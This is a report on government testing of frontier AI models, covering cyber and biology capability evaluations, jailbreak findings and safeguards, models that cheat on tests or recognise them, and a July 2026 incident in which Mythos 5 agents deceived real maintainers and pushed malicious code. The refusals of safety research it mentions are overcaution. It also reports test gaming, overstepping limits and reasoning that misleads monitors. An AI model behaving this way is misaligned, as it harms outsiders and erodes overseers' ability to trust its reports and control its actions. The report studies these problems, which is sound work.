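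AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates this lag by finding the closed model that each open one matches. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. These two gaps give the estimate of 4 to 7 months. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

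AISI considers the evidence from the ranges weaker because there are only a few of them. A model can also stall on a range because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill to continue. The other open model in the study, DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed by about five months on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

Open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would matter most against targets that a weak model can sometimes break into.

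In July 2026 the British and American centers jointly assessed Kimi K3 just before the planned publication of its weights. They used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage it completes in turning a flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

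Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. Its average was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. That gap fits AISI's estimate of the lag. UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

AISI warned against using its estimated lag of 4 to 7 months to predict that an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The open models it studied had caught up with closed models from before the jump in April, and the estimate doesn't measure how quickly open models will match the newer closed ones.

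### Are real attacks increasing?

Real attacks are increasing, although they look less sophisticated than the attacks on Zero Energy. In early November 2026, officials pointed to a surge in software flaws that companies were finding and fixing. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used such flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

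*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combine software meant for testing a company's defenses with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness among those the attackers exploited, and concluded that the tools gave typical attackers no new abilities. AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

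Tests and real incidents give different reasons for concern about AI-assisted hacking. In the incidents, criminals used AI to exploit familiar weaknesses in badly protected systems. Zero Energy suggests that the best models could find new routes through better-protected systems, but the NCSC's account of the autumn attacks contains no sign of this. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged organizations to reassess their defenses.

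### Biology and chemistry

AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, covering the design of experiments, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat them in biology at the start of 2024. By late 2025 the best model scored roughly 61% in biology, and models' chemistry scores were catching up quickly.

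The tests also covered practical advice. Human experts scored 44% on questions about what had gone wrong in a biology experiment, and the best models' scores were almost 90% higher. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts on questions that came with photographs, such as one of a contaminated dish, so a beginner who can't describe a problem could show the model a picture instead.

When AISI asked models to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that researchers use in genetic engineering, the models could find the right sequences online but struggled to put them together in the correct order.

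In one experiment that came closer to measuring uplift, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. Some could use AI models and others had only the internet. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high in the AI group, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. The effect is large, but it applies to writing instructions rather than carrying them out.

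AISI reported that beginners in its internal studies could also succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But more determined people may both use the model more and do better work, so the second finding doesn't show that the model caused their higher success rate.

The main public evidence since then is the trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no significant benefit for beginners in the laboratory but could have missed a moderate one. It used models of about the same generation as the newest ones in AISI's baseline. Together, the two sets of results suggest that the models of that period helped people much more with planning an experiment than with doing it.

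Neither measured the risk of an attack. An attacker would also have to avoid discovery and find a way to use the weapon, and no ethical trial could test the whole sequence. High scores on written questions show that knowledge is less of an obstacle than it used to be. How much this raises the risk depends on which other obstacles had been stopping people.

### How well do safeguards hold?

A jailbreak is a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on many harmful requests. By December 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The answers it obtained this way were about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

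But jailbreaks had become harder to find for some models. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to the older system. The newer one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI thinks a beginner would need far longer, although it hasn't published a test with beginners.

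That improvement was concentrated in biology, where companies had worked hardest. Simple, widely known tricks worked on other recent models, and even the well-defended models were usually easier to break on subjects other than biology. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. According to AISI, this is because protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

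In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. This makes the hours in the December report harder to interpret, because seven hours of expert work is a real obstacle if every attacker has to repeat it but less of one if a program can do the searching. The developer may also notice the attempts and block the account, which a test of the model alone doesn't show.

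Open-weight models need protection that users can't switch off. One idea is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported testing this on open models that work with proteins. The filtering reduced unwanted abilities without much harm to useful ones, but someone might be able to restore the unwanted abilities with further training.

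### Persuasion and emotional reliance

The journal *Science* published AISI's large persuasion experiment in December 2025. Participants discussed political issues with AI models, and researchers compared their views before and after with those of a control group. Larger models changed people's minds more, but extra training in persuasion had a bigger effect than size and let small open models rival much larger ones. A campaign with a modest budget would therefore not need a frontier model.

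Of the instructions the researchers tried, telling models to fill the conversation with facts and evidence made them the most persuasive. It also made them less accurate, and accuracy fell most in two of the most persuasive models. Model size alone doesn't seem to explain the errors. When AISI gave open models of different sizes the same training, the bigger ones were more accurate, but accuracy varied widely among models that companies had trained with their own methods.

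The experiment measured changes in opinion, not votes, among people who had agreed to talk politics with a chatbot, and most people don't regularly do that. AISI also surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to about 13% of eligible voters. In randomized experiments, looking up political issues with AI improved people's knowledge and reduced their belief in misinformation about as much as searching the internet did.

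These findings are compatible, because a chatbot set up to persuade can shift opinions and mislead people, while an ordinary chatbot answering ordinary questions may leave them better informed. The amount of harm depends on how many people talk to chatbots set up to persuade, which AISI did not measure. The institute also noted that some other studies have found more misinformation.

In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, AISI found that a third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year and 4% did so every day. When an AI companion service broke down in June 2025, posts in an online forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual rate, and many people described anxiety or trouble sleeping. The posts show that some users are strongly attached to the service, but people who post during a breakdown are hardly typical. The survey couldn't show whether using AI this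 way harms people or whether lonely people are more likely to do it.

### Would a model act against its users?

In its December 2025 report, AISI distinguished what models could do from what they tended to do. It tested models on 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at getting money and computing power than at copying themselves onto a new machine and staying there. AISI thought they were unlikely to complete the whole process in the real world.

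AISI had no evidence that models tried to copy themselves without being told to. It also used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 test transcripts for signs that models were deliberately underperforming, and found none. A few models did detect that they were being tested and acted differently. The search offers only weak reassurance, because the monitor could catch deliberate underperformance only if it was evident in what the model wrote.

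AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, including safety research. A model that sabotaged this work could make its successors more dangerous without anyone noticing. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* gives this risk as the reason for testing models in simulated research jobs. In an earlier round, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, as research assistants inside an imaginary AI company. It found no sabotage, but two of the models often refused to do the work. Refusals are easier to spot than sabotage, but they would still delay safety research.

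Souly and colleagues also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use. If they can, good behavior in a simulation is less reassuring, because a model might act differently when it believes the work is real.

In April 2026, Kirk, Souly and colleagues ran two tests on four newer Claude models, including Mythos Preview. In the first, the model had an opportunity to sabotage the research but was not prompted to do so. In the second, it took over work in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether it would continue. The second test can detect a model that the first would miss because it would never start sabotage itself but would continue what an earlier agent had started.

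Later in 2026 AISI found more worrying behavior outside this research setting. In September it reported on simulations of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra carried out such activity without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. After an incident in July 2026, when test agents targeted real people, AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack that it had called harmful when questioned separately. Testers therefore can't predict how an agent will behave just by asking it whether an action is harmful.

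## How far can the results be trusted?

A government test is better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't. Some errors, such as stopping a test too early, make a model look less dangerous than it is, while others, such as cheating and leaked questions, make it look more capable than it is. Tests of how a model behaves are also harder to trust, because many models can distinguish a test from real use.

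### Stopping too early

Testers cap the number of tokens an agent can use, since a failing agent could otherwise run up costs indefinitely. An agent that reaches the cap counts as having failed, even if it was about to succeed, so a low cap makes a model look weaker.

AISI measured the size of this error in mid-2026 by running its short hacking tasks with different token caps. For the best models, the estimated time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher cap. AISI had used the lower cap to estimate that time horizons double every 4.7 months. A 60% steeper trend would mean doubling about every 2.9 months, although the 60% and 4.7-month figures cover different sets of models.

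Longer tasks need more tokens. In hacking and software engineering, agents use thousands of tokens on work that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens, so the same cap understates their abilities more than those of older models.

The error is much smaller in some subjects. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow.

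| Test | Usual cap (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

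The usual caps for the software tests were already high, which helps explain the small gains. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack.

Generous test rules can also make models look more capable than they are. In one version of the study, models received feedback on whether each answer was right and could try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated tries raised scores by 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it. Such feedback is fairly realistic for hacking, since a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but less so for biology experiments, where someone following a model's advice might not discover a mistake for weeks.

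The remedy is to test at several caps and report all the results. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that attempts capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. But each doubling of the cap raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain required twice as many extra tokens as the one before. AISI is now trying to predict results at high caps from cheaper runs.

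### Cheating

A model cheats when it reaches the goal in a way that the task forbids or was never meant to allow. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, AISI used another AI model to search transcripts of its hacking tests for cheating. Every model AISI checked had tried to cheat at least sometimes. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases.

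The agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't part of the task, and probed the scoring software for answers. More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI suspects the rate of cheating depends largely on how a developer trains its models.

AISI staff also read transcripts by hand, and they believe no successful cheating has inflated the institute's published results. The reliability of that judgment depends on how well the reviewers can spot cheating. Asking the models doesn't help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

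Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, counted cases where AI agents had cheated successfully on tests. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, agents found answers or walkthroughs online in at least 0.3% of attempts. On an internal CAISI test, agents cheated in at least 4.8% of attempts by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the flaw they were supposed to find. Errors of this size would barely change an average score.

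They can matter far more when a result depends on a few long tasks. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, this time at a 50% success rate. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
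|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this can underrate a model that would have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. METR did not consider any of the three figures reliable. It concluded from other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, and from the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

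Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes, stating the rules clearly in the instructions, and reviewing transcripts. Cheating in a hacking test should be reported separately, because an agent that breaks into the scoring system has still broken into a system, even though it hasn't shown the skill the testers wanted to measure.

### Models that recognize a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with two AISI co-authors, gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers did better than its predecessors.

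Asking models directly whether they are being tested probably overstates how often they notice a test on their own. But agents can pick up clues from their surroundings. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent called OpenClaw, running in an isolated environment on the institute's research platform, had worked out which organization was running it, despite attempts to hide this.

A model that recognizes a test can distort the results in either direction, as Li and colleagues point out. It might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it thinks nothing in the simulation is real. It could also deliberately underperform on a test of ability.

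Studies disagree about how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they had said they were being tested. But Bharadwaj describes research by AISI and the company Goodfire, which found that newer open-weight models mentioned tests more often and that this inflated their safety scores.

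Both findings concern awareness that a model puts into words. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models they examined. A transcript with no mention of a test is therefore weak evidence that the model hadn't noticed it was being tested.

Models' awareness of being tested has already limited what outside testers can conclude. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research could not complete its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because this awareness made the results too hard to interpret.

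More realistic tests would help. Researchers have also adjusted the internal activity of a specially trained model so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users, but outsiders rarely have the access needed to do this with a closed model. Li and colleagues suggest at least publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognizable the test is.

### Leaked questions

A model whose training data included a test's answers can score well without having the skill being tested. Training data that includes published requests from a safeguard test can also make a model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned to refuse those requests but not the same requests in different words.

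Leaks are harder to detect than cheating. When an agent looks up a solution during a test, the search appears in the transcript, but a remembered answer may look like skill. Testers can compare scores on public questions with scores on new ones of similar difficulty, or keep their questions private, as AISI does with many of its hacking tasks. But outsiders can't check whether private questions are any good.

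### What happens when testers change the setup

Institutes from eight countries and the European Commission ran a joint exercise to find out how much their own choices affect the results of agent tests. AISI announced it in July 2025, so the models are old, but the exercise was mainly about methods. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests. The UK led the set on hacking, and Singapore led the set on fraud and leaks of private information.

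In the hacking tests, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open-weight models, E and F, on two public sets of challenges, InterCode and Cybench. They made ten attempts at each task and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of test affected the results most. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded 67.5% of the time on InterCode and 10.5% on Cybench. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect overall, partly because the agents found ways around the missing tools.

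Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, affected only one of the models. When testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on InterCode fell by about 39%, while Model F's results were not sensitive to temperature. Using a single temperature for every model could therefore put one at a disadvantage.

Doubling the token cap from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference, and both models had largely stopped improving before 1 million. A year later, AISI found that newer models were still improving at 50 million. An institute that had set its cap based on the joint exercise would have seriously underrated the newer models.

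Some failures were the testers' fault. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search of the InterCode transcripts found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The agents could still have solved these tasks another way, so the faults don't explain every failure, but they probably lowered the scores.

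For the fraud and privacy tests, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Farsi. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Model A responded safely about 46% of the time on average and Model B about 23%. Responses in English were slightly safer overall, but the pattern varied between models and types of task. Each model had only one run per language, so small differences mean little.

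A score can easily mislead. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the models were worse at following any instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. In another case, an agent created a fake identity for a social security application while describing the task as a simulation. This counted as unsafe, but the agent might have refused if it had thought the request was real.

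### Graders that make mistakes

Seah and colleagues also tested two AI models as graders. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The graders were usually too lenient, which made the agents look safer, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the human reviewers. In one case, the graders labeled a request to move money out of stolen accounts harmless. Some agents also passed after they had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question.

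The humans didn't always agree either, for example on whether an agent could send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some of the disagreement therefore reflects unclear rules, and the institutes recommend settling such cases before testing starts.

Testers can correct for a grader's mistakes if people check a sample of its decisions. Suppose the check shows that the grader passes 95% of safe responses but also 30% of unsafe ones. If it passes 60% of all responses, the true share of safe ones is (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30), or about 46%. The correction works only if the sample resembles the rest of the test, so testers would need a separate check for each language and type of task.

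### Tests that differ from real attacks

Even an accurate score may measure the wrong thing. AISI's ranges, for example, have no security team trying to stop the agent, and running more attempts doesn't make up for that.

Adding defenders would make the test more realistic, although the result would then depend on how good they were. It would be easier to record which of the agent's actions would have set off an alarm, and how early. That would show how much time a competent security team would have had to respond.

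High scores on written biology questions can exaggerate a model's danger, while a trial with beginners may understate it if the likely attacker is a trained biologist.

### Can a test show that an ability is absent?

A single success without cheating proves that a model can do a task, but a failure is weaker evidence because the cause might be a low resource limit, a poor prompt, a broken task or bad luck. Proving that a model can't do a task would require ruling out every prompt, tool, budget and form of extra training available to an attacker, and testers can try only some of these.

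Repeating the test helps rule out bad luck as the reason a model failed. After n failures in a row, a success rate above about 3/n is implausible, so 300 failures would suggest a rate below 1%. But if every attempt used the same inadequate prompt, that prompt could have caused all 300 failures.

The usual reply is that a negative result is informative if the testers searched hard enough. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and s the chance that the test would reveal it. After a negative result, the probability is:

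p(1 − s) ÷ (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

If a danger has a 50% chance of existing and a search has a 90% chance of detecting it if it does, a negative result lowers the probability that it exists to 9%. A negative result from a weaker search lowers it much less. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone who gave such an effect a 50% chance before the trial should still have given it about a 40% chance after the trial found no significant difference.

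Nobody knows s exactly for a frontier model, but testers can often tell when it is low. If scores are still rising at the cap, the search stopped too soon. A negative result is more convincing when scores have leveled off, testers have fixed the faults they found by reading the transcripts, and different teams have failed with different methods.

Testers can also build in a safety margin by setting the warning level well below the point of real danger, so that a model they have underrated still triggers it. The margin has to be larger than the likely error, and AISI's work on caps suggests that this error can be large. The difference between 2 hours and 14 hours is nearly three doublings, or about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 4.7 months. An institute that tested only at the low cap would have needed a margin at least that large to cover this error alone.

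The reply therefore works for models that are far from dangerous. A model that can't get past the first steps of an easy, undefended range, despite good tools and a large budget, is very unlikely to take over a bank. The reply doesn't work for models close to the danger level, because the likely errors are bigger than the margin. It is also weaker for tests of behavior, because a model that recognizes one test may also recognize the next hundred.

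In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a model is safe because it lacks offensive hacking ability. Developers can no longer make that argument for the best models, which have now completed the institute's hardest cyber range. They have to argue instead that safeguards and limits on who can use the models make them safe to release.

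## What happened when test agents acted against real people?

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's hacking tests used the open internet to try to deceive real people and slip malicious code into real software. The attempts failed, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. But the institute then had to pause its riskiest tests for about two months, partly because of its own mistakes.

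### The 122 runs

AISI ran the test to compare a new cyber range with one it already used, not to look for deception. It ran seven models on the two ranges and asked the agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI found 19 "unsanctioned" actions, all in ten of the 122 runs, in which an agent went beyond the task and targeted real people or organizations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
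|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of nine runs, 21% of Mythos 5's total, comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The 95% Wilson interval is 11% to 35%, which is too narrow because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

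That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers and used fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. It also contacted real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. AISI had never seen a model target real people in this way.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious change, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Later that day AISI cut off all access to the models it had been testing and briefed the NCSC, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. It then worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted. AISI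 published its account on 4 August.

The shutdown came quickly after the alarm, but the behavior had started three days earlier. By then, people outside AISI had done much of the work of preventing harm. A maintainer refused the malicious change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that some of the agents' actions had real but limited effects, and that several failed attempts came close to succeeding.

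### What AISI got wrong

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly to match what a human attacker could do. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Nobody told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. Until then, it hadn't been clear that models already trained to respect limits needed such instructions.

A faulty setup made matters worse. In some runs, the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks models are more likely to break rules when a task is nearly impossible. But the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly, so the faulty setup can't fully explain the behavior.

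AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and it admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Its own study of cheating, published on 21 July, four days before the behavior began, gave it good reason to do so, because agents in that study had attacked machines that weren't part of the task. The institute already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, but not in its cyber ranges. It also had no monitoring designed to watch these runs in real time. Such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the agents sooner.

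Some of these choices are easier to defend than others. AISI had to switch off the filters to measure the models' full ability. Internet access makes a test more realistic, but AISI could have limited and monitored it. The misconfigured tasks served no purpose.

### Why did Mythos 5 attack real people?

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, AISI couldn't say to what extent the model believed this. To find out, AISI replayed the incident with a simulated internet for its October follow-up.

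AISI took the running summary of the agent's work from just before the malicious change and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Researchers then either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it directly about the maintainer. With about four additions, it said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with all 16, it attacked every time it was allowed to continue. When AISI also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

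These results are hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding, because more information changed the model's answers much more readily than its actions. AISI's explanation is "motivated reasoning", or reasoning that favors whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task. For example, Mythos 5 often concluded from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the project's maintainer was an AI agent, even though human programmers use such assistants too.

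AISI identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the idea that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability probably isn't the cause. AISI suspects that the model's training favored completing tasks, but its evidence is indirect because it doesn't have details of the training.

Such reasoning can also mislead the people or programs monitoring a model. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

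To find out how common the behavior was, AISI tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, so the model was already stuck. The rates therefore give little indication of how common the behavior is in ordinary use.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not going ahead in other runs |
|---|---|---|
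| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 scored zero, but it might go further where an attack was easier. The newer Anthropic models scored low, but they raised the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. AISI says it can't confidently credit the training.

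GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain because it stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

### A useful discovery or a self-made danger?

AISI describes the incident as the kind of behavior it exists to uncover before developers widely release more capable models. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and the institute detected the activity through its own procedures. In its later simulations, six of the eight models, from two companies, sometimes attempted similar attacks. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic itself called the model's behavior severe.

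AISI's description of the test as "a controlled evaluation" is harder to accept, because the agents were acting on the open internet and the people they targeted had not agreed to take part. The October simulations produced the same kind of behavior without putting any outsiders at risk. AISI could fairly reply that it knew what to simulate only because of the incident, and that models sometimes notice when they are in a simulation. The accident was informative for those reasons, but live attacks on strangers are still not an acceptable way to test models.

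Critics put more of the blame on the institute. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, said it had "accidentally attacked other companies". Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* argues that giving the agents internet access and relying on prompts to contain them created the conditions for misconduct. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, such tests usually set up a path for an attack, so the models don't necessarily go rogue on their own. AISI accepts part of this criticism and says its design choices enabled the behavior "to some degree".

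The critics are right that AISI created the opportunity by giving the agents open internet access, without which they couldn't have reached the maintainer. But the setup doesn't explain why Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or why it sometimes attacked in the follow-up despite a written instruction not to. The model evidently had a tendency to act this way, and AISI's mistakes exposed real people to it. AISI's evidence comes entirely from hacking challenges, so it is unknown how often the model would act this way in ordinary work.

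Companies have had similar incidents. Anthropic found four in hacking tests built by an outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Those agents had more reason to think their targets were fictional than Mythos 5 had at AISI. OpenAI had to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In a first scan of its own tests, the evaluator METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

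Out-Law notes that some commentators suspected the companies had disclosed their incidents to show off how powerful their models were. That suspicion applies less to AISI, which has no model to sell, though it does have a reputation to protect.

An outside review could help settle how much blame AISI deserves. In August AISI said it intended to work with METR on one, and by October it was sharing the transcripts. METR had apparently not published a review by mid-November. It moved faster in OpenAI's case, publishing a review with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, by late August. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found that review far more revealing than OpenAI's own report, which had left most of the important questions unanswered.

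AISI has been candid about its mistakes, and Anthropic analyzed the incident separately. But Anthropic has its own interest in how people explain its model's behavior. Until METR reports, AISI is in much the same position as the companies Sunak said should not mark their own homework.

### Two months without the riskiest tests

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It did not resume most of its evaluation work until the week of 1 October, about nine weeks after the alarm, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several AISI teams worked on the security changes, with support from the NCSC.

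If the best models' time horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months, it grew by more than a third during the two-month pause. AISI still continued some research, including the simulations with GPT-6 Astra that it reported in September.

Before resuming its riskiest tests, AISI tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring agents as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and test environments. In October it also published advice to developers, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models.

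The stricter controls could make the tests less accurate. A real attacker's agent can download whatever tools it needs, so a test agent with restricted network access may look weaker than it would be in practice. AISI wants its new network controls to keep the tests realistic, but it will need to check how much the controls lower the scores.

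## What can governments see, and who decides?

In Britain and the United States, government testers see only what developers agree to show them. The European Commission can demand access and fine a company that refuses, although lawyers dispute how far those powers apply before a model goes on sale. One government can also restrict what another sees. In September 2026, while AISI was still rebuilding the security of its riskiest tests, the White House asked American companies not to share their new models with AISI.

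### Five levels of access

Access can mean anything from an ordinary customer account to a complete copy of the model.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can learn | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What customers can get the model to do, and how well its safeguards hold | What the model could do without safeguards |
| An early version | Dangers the developer can still fix before release | Changes the developer makes after the test |
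| A version without safeguards | The model's full ability | How hard the safeguards are to get past |
| Internal documents | How the developer trained and tested the model, and how its own staff use it | Anything the company didn't record or hand over |
| The model's weights | What happens inside the model, and how further training changes it | How the company uses and monitors the model |

Governments sometimes test an early version of a model, which may differ from the one that goes on sale. In November 2025, for example, AISI reported on tests of a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. If a developer keeps training a model after such a test, someone has to check that the results still apply.

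In the July hacking tests, AISI switched off what OpenAI calls cyber classifiers, separate programs that screen for hacking. That doesn't remove a model's trained tendency to refuse, so a tester who wants a version without any safeguards may need the developer to remove both.

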